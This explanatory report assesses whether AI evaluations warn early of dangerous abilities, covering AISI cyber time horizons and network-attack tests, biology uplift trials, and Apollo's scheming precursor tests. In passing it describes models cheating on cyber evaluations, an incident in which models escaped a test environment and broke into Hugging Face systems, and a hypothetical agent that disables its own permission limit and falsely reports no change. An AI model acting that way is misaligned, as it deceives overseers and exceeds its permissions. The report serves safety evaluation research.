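Research benchmarks measure what a model achieves, so they don't rely on people's opinions. In one internal test, Anthropic asks each new model to make training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and that the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Most of that rise came before METR's assessment, so by then there was already a visible sign that models were becoming much more useful for research engineering.

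To turn that sign into a warning, someone would have had to decide in advance what speed-up on the test corresponded to a doubling of progress. A 52-fold gain on one piece of code does not make a laboratory 52 times as productive, since most code has less room for improvement and much of a researcher's work is not optimization. By August, Anthropic's most concrete task-based tests had also started to saturate, which made them less able to distinguish between models. Benzinga (2026) reports that the company therefore became less confident in its view that research was not yet twice as fast.

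In November, Kinniment and colleagues expanded METR's measurements with tasks that call for judgment, and models did poorly on them. In one task, models designed evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first task is much closer to real AI research than the second, but its results depend on what METR's staff consider a good evaluation.

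### Faster research without better judgment

METR's researchers did not find model-designed evaluations useful, but in METR's pilot, people worked nearly twice as fast with Claude Fable 5 as with an older model. These results are compatible because people in the pilot could guide the model, and the goal was easy to measure. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement. With AI, they try far more ideas, though people still think of most of them.

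An invented project shows how large the effect could be. AI does nearly all the programming, but it doesn't help to choose the experiment or shorten the computer run:

| Stage | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experiment | 1 day | 1 day |
| Writing the code | 6 days | 0.6 days |
| Waiting for the computer run | 3 days | 3 days |
| Total | 10 days | 4.6 days |

The project finishes 2.2 times as fast, but the researcher's own work falls from seven days to 1.6, a 4.4-fold speed-up. An employee could therefore truthfully report a much bigger speed-up than the laboratory achieves. A model could produce both speed-ups even if it scored zero on a test of choosing experiments.

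Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project in the example would still take four days, so faster coding could never make it more than 2.5 times as fast. To speed it up further, the laboratory would need more computing power, or AI that chooses experiments well enough to avoid wasted runs. Chan and Huamani report that METR found no bottleneck holding back Anthropic's progress, although Anthropic redacted the details. METR also concluded that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model. Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested this might change soon.

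Tests of judgment are therefore poor indicators of a doubling in the pace of research, since anyone who had waited for models to pass them would probably have missed it. They are better suited to the other case in Anthropic's policy, in which models could replace the whole research staff. That has not happened, so the low scores were correct. It is still unknown whether scores would rise early enough to warn of such a replacement, because the tests are new and no developer has reached that point.

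## The length of cyberattack tasks AI can complete

Researchers can compare trends in AI's cyberattack abilities with both later measurements and real-world events. The main measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested leading models since 2023 and applies METR's time horizon to cyberattacks. AISI estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 that it was doubling every 4.7 months. Two models released in April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did far better than either trend implied.

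### Two trends and two new models

AISI calculates the horizon from what it calls narrow tasks, in which a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a self-contained test system. AISI explains in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) that these tasks cover only some of the skills a real attack needs. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It requires 80% success instead of METR's usual 50% and limits a model to 2.5 million tokens per task.

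AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example. Under these conditions, the model would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, as long as they resemble AISI's own. Sonnet 4.5 came out at the end of September 2025. From that starting point, the two trends imply:

| Doubling time | Horizon after six months | Date when the horizon reaches eight hours |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 27 minutes | January 2029 |
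| 4.7 months | 39 minutes | August 2027 |

Mythos Preview came out just over six months after Sonnet 4.5. AISI had only six tasks that take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time, and the sixth as well after AISI removed the token limit. Sonnet 4.5 was not the best model at cyberattacks when it came out, so the table's starting point is somewhat too low. But even doubling it would give only 54 and 78 minutes.

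Models can also cheat on such tasks, for example by searching the internet for the solution. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model AISI checked for cheating tried it at least some of the time. AISI reviews its test records by hand and knows of no cheating that raised its published results.

Only the eight-month trend was public before the new models came out. AISI published it in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* in December 2025 as "an estimated upper bound" on the doubling time, which left room for faster growth. AISI didn't publish its February estimate until May, alongside the results that exceeded it. Outsiders therefore can't check that AISI made the estimate before it had those results, although an evaluator has little reason to invent a trend that failed so badly.

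The change from eight months to 4.7 months may also be smaller than it looks. The chart in the December report starts in early 2023, while the February estimate covers only the period since late 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared. METR's trend similarly became much steeper when METR left out older models.

AISI describes its curve as "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law", and in May it could not tell whether the two new models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. But AISI also tracks the rate of progress to help governments prepare, which requires some assumption about future progress. The simplest assumption, that the trend will continue, failed in the spring of 2026.

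Epoch AI (2026), in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks into an index, similar to its general one, and estimated how far two models were ahead of the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90% interval 3–13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1–5 months). These estimates are only partly independent of AISI's finding, because the index includes AISI's tests.

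### What leaving out one model can detect

AISI fitted the February trend to a small number of models, so it checked whether any one of them had a large influence on the result. Leaving out a single model gave doubling times ranging from 4.1 to 5.0 months. Starting from 16 minutes, the horizon after six months would be 44 minutes at the faster rate and 37 minutes at the slower one, both far below eight hours.

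The check is good evidence that no single model produced the trend, but it cannot detect a change that begins with the next model. It also misses any error that affects all the models, because every version of the calculation uses the same tasks, human times and token limit. For instance, if experts overestimated how long the longest tasks take people, every version includes those overestimates. If one developer's models were unusual, leaving out one of them would still keep the others in the sample.

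Other researchers have found similar doubling times with different tasks. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) estimated a doubling time of about five months from five public benchmarks. A later study by the firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019, as The Decoder reported in *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

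But the horizons themselves differ greatly. The best models Peters tested in mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, while AISI reported more than an hour for the same period. Part of the gap may exist because Peters gave each model only one attempt at a task, a limitation that Peters (2025) noted in *extending cyber task horizons*. At five months per doubling, a tenfold difference amounts to almost 17 months of progress. The two studies could therefore give very different dates for when models would reach a one-hour horizon, even though they nearly agree on the speed of progress.

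### Why the horizon became so hard to measure

AISI, like METR, has too few tasks that the best models fail. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and Mythos Preview did not fail any of the long ones. A model that could handle 15-hour tasks and one that could handle 60-hour tasks might both have a perfect record on these tasks.

The token limit causes some failures that models would otherwise avoid. When AISI removed it, success rates were so high that AISI could not calculate a horizon. A horizon measured under the limit therefore partly reflects how efficiently a model uses tokens. In *More compute, more capability*, published in July 2026, AISI found that the number of tokens a model needs for a task rises roughly in proportion to the time a person needs. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week of work takes billions, so a fixed limit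 stops models on the longest tasks first.

This mattered less for older models, which tended to get stuck early and gained little from a bigger budget, as AISI observed in March 2026. Newer models keep making progress, so the same limit hides more of their ability. AISI's July results show how much:

| Token limit per task | Horizon of one recent model | Horizon at the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 million | About 40 minutes | About 2 hours |
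| 50 million | About 4 hours | About 14 hours |

For models released over the previous year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the higher limit. A 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months. A government that relied on the lower limit would have underestimated both how capable the leading models were and how fast they were improving.

An attacker could also use more tokens than the lower limit allows. A run of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* At that rate, 2.5 million tokens cost about $2.

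Two hours seems low for the frontier, given that Mythos Preview had completed every task of eight hours or more under the same limit. The figure is probably this low because AISI fits its curve to all the tasks, and models still fail some of the shorter ones. An earlier version of Mythos Preview succeeded at only 73% of the tasks AISI rates as expert level, even with 50 million tokens. Two hours is still about twice what the 4.7-month trend implies for early July 2026.

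The 14-hour figure is longer than the longest task AISI had in May, so unless AISI has since added longer ones, the figure depends on extending the curve past the data. AISI had published no newer estimate of the cyber time horizon by late October 2026.

### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI also tests models on two simulated networks, where a model must carry out a whole attack instead of a single exercise. "The Last Ones" simulates a company network with about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The abstract of AISI's earlier paper, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, gives 14 hours. "Cooling Tower" simulates an industrial control system, and the attack has seven steps. Models could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

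| Model | Completed "The Last Ones" | Completed "Cooling Tower" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Never | Never |
| Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |

Ten attempts are too few to measure success rates precisely. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate from 26% to 88%, and three out of ten with 7% to 65%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore be no better at the first network than the older one, though it was the first model to complete the second network. AISI points out that its estimates can change considerably between versions of the same model, so testing only at each release could miss an improvement.

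The horizon gave almost no early warning of success on these networks, which are closer to the real target than the narrow tasks are. The horizon and the network results both jumped with the same model. A company that waited for a horizon of several hours before preparing for whole-network attacks would have seen both results in the same spring.

Partial progress on the network gave slightly more warning. An August 2024 version of GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of "The Last Ones", and Opus 4.6 averaged 16 in February 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The first version of Mythos Preview, which completed the attack three times, averaged 22 steps. A straight line through the two earlier averages would reach 22 in about September 2026, but Mythos Preview reached it in April, so the forecast would have been about five months late.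 That is similar to Epoch AI's estimate for its index. But two points are a very weak basis for a line, and nobody published this forecast in advance.

A model that completes either network could still fail against a real company. In these tests, the models start with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and they are not penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that in March 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre judged the activity of the models then available to be noisy and fairly easy to detect. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested models on another set of simulated networks and found that results varied greatly from run to run and that the models left warning signs when they faced defenses.

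RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends tests with active defenders, partly because tests on undefended networks may soon be saturated too. AISI is building such tests. Until it has results, success on its current networks is best treated as a sign that a model could attack a small, poorly defended organization.

### How quickly other models catch up

Defenders have more time if only one company has a dangerous model and restricts access to it. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it estimated that another company would need six to 18 months to release a model with similar cyber capabilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), that estimate quickly came into doubt. On 30 April, AISI reported that GPT-5.5 had completed "The Last Ones" and beaten Mythos Preview on a range of narrower tasks.

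Anthropic's estimate gave a date but no threshold for what counts as similar, so both its critics and its defenders can point to a result that supports them. Epoch AI found that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview, and that several of the benchmarks were near saturation. On harder benchmarks, the version Anthropic gave to its partners was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting known flaws.

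Open-weight models matter even more for defenders because anyone can download them and run them without the developer's safeguards. In July 2026 AISI found that the best open-weight models it had tested performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open-weight models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026.

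AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat that spring's jump. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test with its American counterpart, found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 performed significantly below the leading cyber models. Kimi K3's developer released it on 16 July, only about three months after Mythos Preview, so the result neither confirms nor refutes a gap of four to seven months.

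### Flaws and break-ins outside the laboratory

If the measurements reflect real ability, people who use these models should find more flaws in real software. Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos Preview and up to $100 million in credits to search their own code. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 notable organizations recorded. Their count was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May.

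The timing of the 3.6-fold increase in flaws recorded in May fits the jump in the test results, but the extra money could also explain it. An organization that searches 3.6 times as much might find 3.6 times as many flaws even if its model is no better than the last one. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had already checked their code with several AI tools before Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that the clearest improvement was in exploiting them.

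Most of AISI's tasks require a model to exploit a flaw as well as find it, so the horizon on these tasks may have risen sharply without an equal gain in finding flaws. The rise in recorded flaws also came at the same time as the break in the trend, so it is some evidence that the tests measure something real, but not that they give advance warning.

Attacks on real systems provide more direct evidence. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cyber evaluation had escaped their test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face (*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Center for Strategic and International Studies). Success against a real company partly answers the objection that simulated networks are too easy. However, agents in an AISI test failed in their attempts against real organizations later that month, according to the incident report quoted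 in Willison (2026).

In its May post, AISI warned that British organizations would have to deal with growing cyber risks "in the coming months". This was broadly right but too vague to score. The National Cyber Security Centre had earlier predicted that by 2027 AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more effective and efficient. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) gives the confidence in this judgment as 95% to 100%. Even with a date and a probability, this forecast is also too vague to score, because it has no measure of effectiveness and almost any outcome could count as a success.

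No capability test could have predicted the OpenAI incident by itself, because the models also had to do something that nobody had asked them to do. It is fairer to test the indicator against the capability level that OpenAI calls Critical, which the company first suspected in its Astra model in August 2026 and confirmed in September. AISI had reported the completion of both simulated networks about three months before OpenAI first suspected Critical capability. A developer that had chosen this result in advance as its alert threshold would have had a correct warning about three months ahead, seven months less than the developer in the earlier example needed. However, AISI had not linked the result to OpenAI's Critical level, so the match is visible only in hindsight.

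## Biology benchmarks and help for novices in the laboratory

In biology, researchers have traced most of the connection between one indicator, the Virology Capabilities Test, and its target. The test consists of questions about how to solve problems in virology experiments. The target is AI that enables an untrained person to do the laboratory work behind a biological weapon. Researchers call such help uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with AI than without it.

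In 2025 the leading model scored twice as high as expert virologists on the test, and novices with AI did far better on written biology questions than novices without it. But in a laboratory trial that summer, novices with AI were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

SecureBio, a biosecurity research group, and the Center for AI Safety published the test in 2025. Each question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects all the true ones and no others. Random guessing would succeed one time in 16 with four statements and one in 1,024 with ten. Expert virologists, who could use the internet but not AI or their colleagues, averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialties. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, and outscored 94% of the experts on questions from each expert's own specialties.

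Companies had been using comparisons between models and experts for reassurance, because a model that knew less than the experts probably couldn't replace one as a tutor. In a post for METR (2026), Righetti, a co-author of the laboratory trial, points out that models now outperform experts on most biology benchmarks, so these tests can no longer rule out the danger by themselves.

The meaning of a high score is much less clear. *Section 2*, a summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives that model's score as 57.4%, up from 48.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test still separates the two models, so it is not saturated. But no agreed rule links a score of 44%, 48% or 57% to an amount of practical help or to a date, so nobody can say whether o3's score was a false alarm or a warning that came early.

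### Novices at a computer

A model's knowledge is only dangerous in this way if an untrained person can use it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten people from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with AI and tasks with only the internet. Another 47, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, usually did one longer task each. Some tasks allowed up to 13 hours. The AI users could consult several models, including o3, and nearly 90% of them showed no sign of difficulty getting past the models' safeguards.

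Zhang and colleagues describe novices with AI as 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio, which compares successes per failure rather than success rates. Novices without AI were right about 5% of the time, or 5 successes for every 95 failures. Multiplying those odds by 4.16 gives a success rate of about 18%, which is roughly three and a half times as high.

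On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% without AI and 27.7% with it, while experts scored 22.2%. But the models alone often did better than the novices who used them. On a test of molecular biology, the best model scored 49.2% and novices with AI scored 25.3%. People who deferred more to the models tended to do better. On one general exam, novices with AI beat every model, though a few participants had found the exam's questions online.

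AI did not help novices with a long virology task, on which they scored 53.4% with it and 58.2% without it. Zhang and colleagues gave everyone the most important scientific paper on the subject, which they think left less for AI to contribute. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

The written results depend on only ten people, some participants had experience in testing language models, and nobody did any laboratory work. More importantly, most of the tasks were benchmark questions, many of a kind that the models were already known to answer well, so a novice could raise their score considerably by copying o3's answers. The study shows that people can get this knowledge out of the models, but what it measures is still closer to benchmark performance than to novices' success in the laboratory.

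### Novices in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) came much closer to the target. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Everyone received four hours of training in using AI. A statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet only. The AI group could choose among the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off, so they can't explain the result.

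For eight weeks, participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day. They had a goal for each task but no instructions, so they had to find a method and choose the materials themselves. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks out of five: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

The researchers registered this outcome before the trial began, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The researchers lowered the standard for producing the virus after the trial, but before they learned who was in which group.

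| Task completed | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Cell culture (core) | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all the core tasks. The risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it, was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

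The benefit was clearest in cell culture, with a risk ratio of 1.25 and a P value of 0.059. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favor would occur by chance about 6% of the time. Hong and colleagues ran such a test for four tasks. If AI made no difference on any of them and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 22%. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and statistically significant, at 80% against 63%. But excluding people who dropped out can make the two groups less comparable.

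### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and outside forecasters had also expected a large gap. Far fewer people succeeded in either group. Active Site, the non-profit that ran the trial, says in its summary, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, that one or two lucky participants can swing the result when numbers are this low. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79.

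Suppose that AI really doubles a novice's odds of success, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to 12.4%. A trial of this size would detect the difference only 36% of the time. If AI tripled the odds, the trial would still miss the effect 27% of the time. A rough formula for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (1.645 + 1.645)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where *p₁* and *p₂* are the two success rates. One 1.645 limits the chance of a false positive to 5%, and the other gives a 95% chance of detecting a real effect. To detect a rise from 6.6% to 12.4%, the trial would have needed about 550 people per group, or seven times as many as it had.

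The trial does rule out a very large effect for these novices and models. Its main result is compatible with AI users doing anywhere from about 10 percentage points worse to about 7 points better. The researchers had planned for a gap of almost 22 points, which is well outside that range.

Whether this is reassuring depends on how much uplift would be dangerous. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends that researchers design each trial around the smallest effect that would worry them, and gives a fivefold improvement as an example. The upper limit in this trial was 2.62, so the result is good evidence against a fivefold effect but doesn't rule out a twofold one.

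After seeing the low completion rates, Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in one statistical model. It estimated a 1.42-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helped at all. They also broke four of the tasks into smaller steps, and the AI group was ahead at 21 of 22. This count is weaker evidence than it may seem, because a person must complete the earlier steps to reach a later one, so an early lead carries forward. Together, these results make a modest benefit more likely than none, but the researchers chose the combined analysis after the fact, so a new trial would be a better test.

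### Why better answers led to so little finished work

Text may be a poor way to teach hands-on skill. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to keep equipment sterile. Professional scientists may have a similar experience. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI a lot but get less help from it in the laboratory.

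The differences between tasks do not fit this explanation well, though. Hong and colleagues had expected cell culture to be hard for novices because it depends on skills usually learned from a mentor. Yet more than half of the internet group managed it, and it was the task on which AI seemed to help most. AI users did slightly worse than the internet group at molecular cloning, which involves a lot of planning at a computer. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, warn biosecurity professionals against relying on attackers' lack of laboratory experience, since the simplest kinds of misuse require only foundational skills.

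Participants may also have used the models badly. For example, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph of a failed experiment. Zhang and colleagues' novices also did worse with the models than the models did alone. But participants who used AI more did not clearly do better at cell culture. The interval for that comparison is wide, and people whose cells kept dying may have used AI more because they had more questions.

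Some of the models' advice was wrong. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports an analysis by SecureBio and RAND of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks. The analysis focused on molecular cloning, in which participants first had to choose suitable materials and a method. The models should have been especially useful for this part because participants could do it entirely on a computer.

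According to the original analysis, 60 people in the AI group requested materials and 56 of them requested the right ones. But many requested several alternatives and then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 33 used the right materials, and 29 of those also used a suitable method. Twelve people succeeded.

This makes the hands-on work look less difficult. Twelve people succeeded, so the success rate in the laboratory was 21% if 56 people had a sound plan, but 41% if only 29 did. If AI had given all 60 people a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% of the internet group. That estimate is optimistic, because the people who found the right plan may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues also treat 41% as the highest plausible rate.

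They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written requests better, so a new trial could find more uplift. This is plausible, but it again predicts laboratory results from answers at a computer, and such predictions were too high in 2025. Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models improve, which would test the prediction.

### Trials with trained biologists

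People who know some biology can recognize bad advice and ask better questions, so AI might make them dangerous before it makes novices dangerous. An early OpenAI study, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (January 2024), included such people. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students did written research tasks. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet.

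With AI, the experts' accuracy rose by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues give the study's overall uplift as 1.15, meaning that scores were 15% higher with AI. The title describes a goal, since one measurement of one model cannot show that a danger is approaching.

Later trials found larger gains. Anthropic ran one for Claude Opus 4.5 in which biologists planned how to reconstruct a virus. Vaccaro and colleagues list the uplift as 1.97. The uplift on the same task was 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Mythos Preview. Biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 on average with AI and 0.37 with only the internet, where 1 is a perfect plan.

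In the virology trial, the plans people made with Mythos Preview contained an average of 4.3 critical failures, and none was complete (*Section 2*). Plans made with Opus 4.6 had averaged 6.6. If one critical failure is enough to ruin the work, a plan with four is no more usable than one with six or seven, even though it scores higher. Planning scores can therefore rise for several generations of models before anyone can carry out the plans. That would give a long lead time, but nobody yet knows how long.

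Scores don't always improve with newer models, either. People made more critical failures with Opus 4.6 than with the older Opus 4.5, with which they averaged 5.6. In a different planning task, Anthropic tested Sonnet 3.7 twice and found a statistically significant uplift of 2.1, then a non-significant uplift of 1.5. A warning threshold of 2 would have been crossed in the first trial but not the second.

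Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial with trained biologists. In the METR post, Righetti says that teams of experts are harder to recruit than novices and that success is harder to define when people are designing something new. Such research also needs stricter oversight because the results could be misused. The lack of trials with experts is a serious gap in the evidence, because experts might avoid the mistakes that held back the novices, or might already know most of what they could learn from the models.

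Companies have had to make decisions without this evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that its model Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. The company also treats several of its models as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the later Mythos 5.1, wants the company to run more evaluations with people and to have independent experts assess the risk. The 2025 laboratory trial tested much older models, so it can neither confirm nor refute Anthropic's judgments.

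### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Developers can't run an eight-week trial for every new model. Vaccaro and colleagues propose using earlier trials to estimate how uplift depends on benchmark scores:

uplift = b₀ + b₁ × (score on benchmark 1) + b₂ × (score on benchmark 2) + ...

Researchers would fit the *b*s to models already tested in human trials. To predict a new model's uplift, they would then need only its benchmark scores. They would still run a human trial occasionally as a check, and whenever the predicted uplift passed a preset threshold.

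Suppose that three models scored 20%, 30% and 45% on one benchmark, and that trials measured uplifts of 1.1, 1.3 and 1.6. The fitted line is

uplift = 0.7 + 2 × score

A new model that scores 57% has a predicted uplift of 1.84. If the threshold is 2, the developer can release the model without a trial, but a score above 65% would require one.

This would turn a benchmark into an indicator that outsiders could test, since it would produce a number for each AI model before the trial took place. However, Vaccaro and colleagues have not fitted the statistical model, and there is very little data to fit it to. Their review of public studies contains nine numerical estimates of uplift, seven of them from Anthropic, for several different planning tasks. A statistical model with three benchmarks has four coefficients to estimate, so it would have about two observations for each. Like the "kitchen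 sink" regression of stock returns, it could easily fit past data well and forecast badly. Only one large trial has studied novices in the laboratory, which is not enough to estimate a slope.

Benchmark scores have also risen together, so the regression could not show which of them matters, and a forecast based on the model's release date might be just as accurate.

The relationship between benchmark scores and uplift may also not be linear. Someone making a virus has to succeed at every stage, so the chances multiply. If a novice has a 50% chance at each of three independent stages, the chance of completing all three is 12.5%. If better advice raises each chance to 70%, the overall chance rises to 34%, almost three times as high. But if one stage remains nearly impossible, improvement at the others hardly matters. The regression could then predict a steady increase in uplift while the real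 uplift stayed close to 1 for years, then rose quickly once models could help with the last difficult stage.

The trials in turn use harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones, and Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check that the harmless tasks are good substitutes. In the main text, they suggest that uplift on a substitute should predict uplift on similar tasks with an out-of-sample R² above 0.25, but in the appendix they recommend a correlation of at least 0.25. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an R² of only about 0.06, so the appendix's threshold would allow much weaker substitutes.

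Better benchmarks may help predict uplift. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks based on raw data from routine experiments. Everyday laboratory work includes failed experiments and unclear images, which benchmarks built from carefully chosen figures in papers may leave out. The new tasks resemble this work more closely, but only trials with people can show whether they predict uplift better.

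Righetti suggests running such trials about twice a year to check the benchmarks that companies use in between. Finding staff is a bigger obstacle than money. Four people worked full-time on the Active Site trial for more than a year. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million to create the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for another biology benchmark, and adding another model to a trial costs little.

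Trials are also slow. This one began in June 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results almost eight months later. If a developer runs a trial every six months, waits eight months for the result and takes six months to build a safeguard, it would need 20 months of warning. Righetti therefore advises companies to develop safeguards before a trial shows they are needed. The proposal also assumes that a company can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released, which it cannot do for an open-weight model.

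## Precursor tests for scheming

An AI system schemes when it covertly pursues goals that its developers or users do not share. For instance, an agent that manages a company's software might switch off a limit on its own permissions and report that it changed nothing. Models that are better at scheming are harder to catch, so evaluators want a warning before any model becomes good at it.

A precursor evaluation tests for a simpler ability that a model would need before it could scheme. *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (Meinke, 2025), from the evaluation group Apollo Research, names three requirements for scheming. The model must pursue a goal persistently, understand its own situation, and conclude that deception would serve the goal. If a model can't scheme without understanding its situation, failing a good test of that understanding is evidence that it can't scheme,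 and passing is an early warning that it may be able to.

Apollo Research built precursor tests for scheming in May 2024 and later compared them with more direct tests of scheming. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) describes the results. Apollo considered the precursor tests' predictive power clearly insufficient for high-stakes decisions.

### Apollo's comparison

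Some of the precursor tests were about self-reasoning. To finish a task, the model had to notice that something in its own setup was getting in the way. Others tested whether the model could keep track of what another person knew and act accordingly. Apollo never published these tests, but it based its assessment of OpenAI's GPT-4o on them.

In December 2024 Apollo released the direct tests, in which a model has a goal, discovers that its developers or users want something else, and has an opportunity to deceive or undermine them. Every test in both sets had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with fewer hints at each level of difficulty. Apollo ran each test 100 times on each of 22 models.

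It first checked whether the difficulty levels worked as intended. This is how the easy and medium versions compared:

| | Higher score on easy version | Equal scores | Higher score on medium version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor tests | 75.9% | 15.8% | 8.3% |
| Scheming tests | 55.3% | 36.8% | 7.9% |

Ties became much more common between the medium and hard versions because many models scored zero on both, and a test cannot rank models that all score zero.

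Apollo then compared both sets with an index of general capability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursors and 0.412 for the scheming tests, and the second figure was not statistically significant. With 22 models, its 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.71, so general capability could be almost unrelated to the scheming scores or quite strongly related to them.

Apollo next searched for a pair of thresholds that would have worked as an alarm but, even with hindsight, did not find a good one. Suppose evaluators give a warning when a model averages 0.3 on the precursors, and consider a scheming score above 0.1 dangerous. A model that scores 0.25 on the precursors and 0.4 on the scheming tests is then a miss. Apollo tried ten values for each threshold, or 100 pairs per difficulty level. Some pairs had few misses, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high, at 0.85 for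 example, that few scores counted as dangerous. Many of the more useful pairs had misses, and there were also false alarms.

If the precursor capabilities develop before the ability to scheme, models should also score higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests. They mostly did on the easy and medium versions of the precursor tests, but not on the hard ones. Apollo calls this a check of "temporal ordering", although it compares scores rather than dates.

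Finally, Apollo fitted straight lines to predict scheming scores from precursor scores, both within and across difficulty levels. The R² values were low. The easy precursors were somewhat useful, while the hard ones were neutral or misleading. Apollo adds that a real forecaster would have done worse, because they could not have known in advance which scheming tests would be most predictable.

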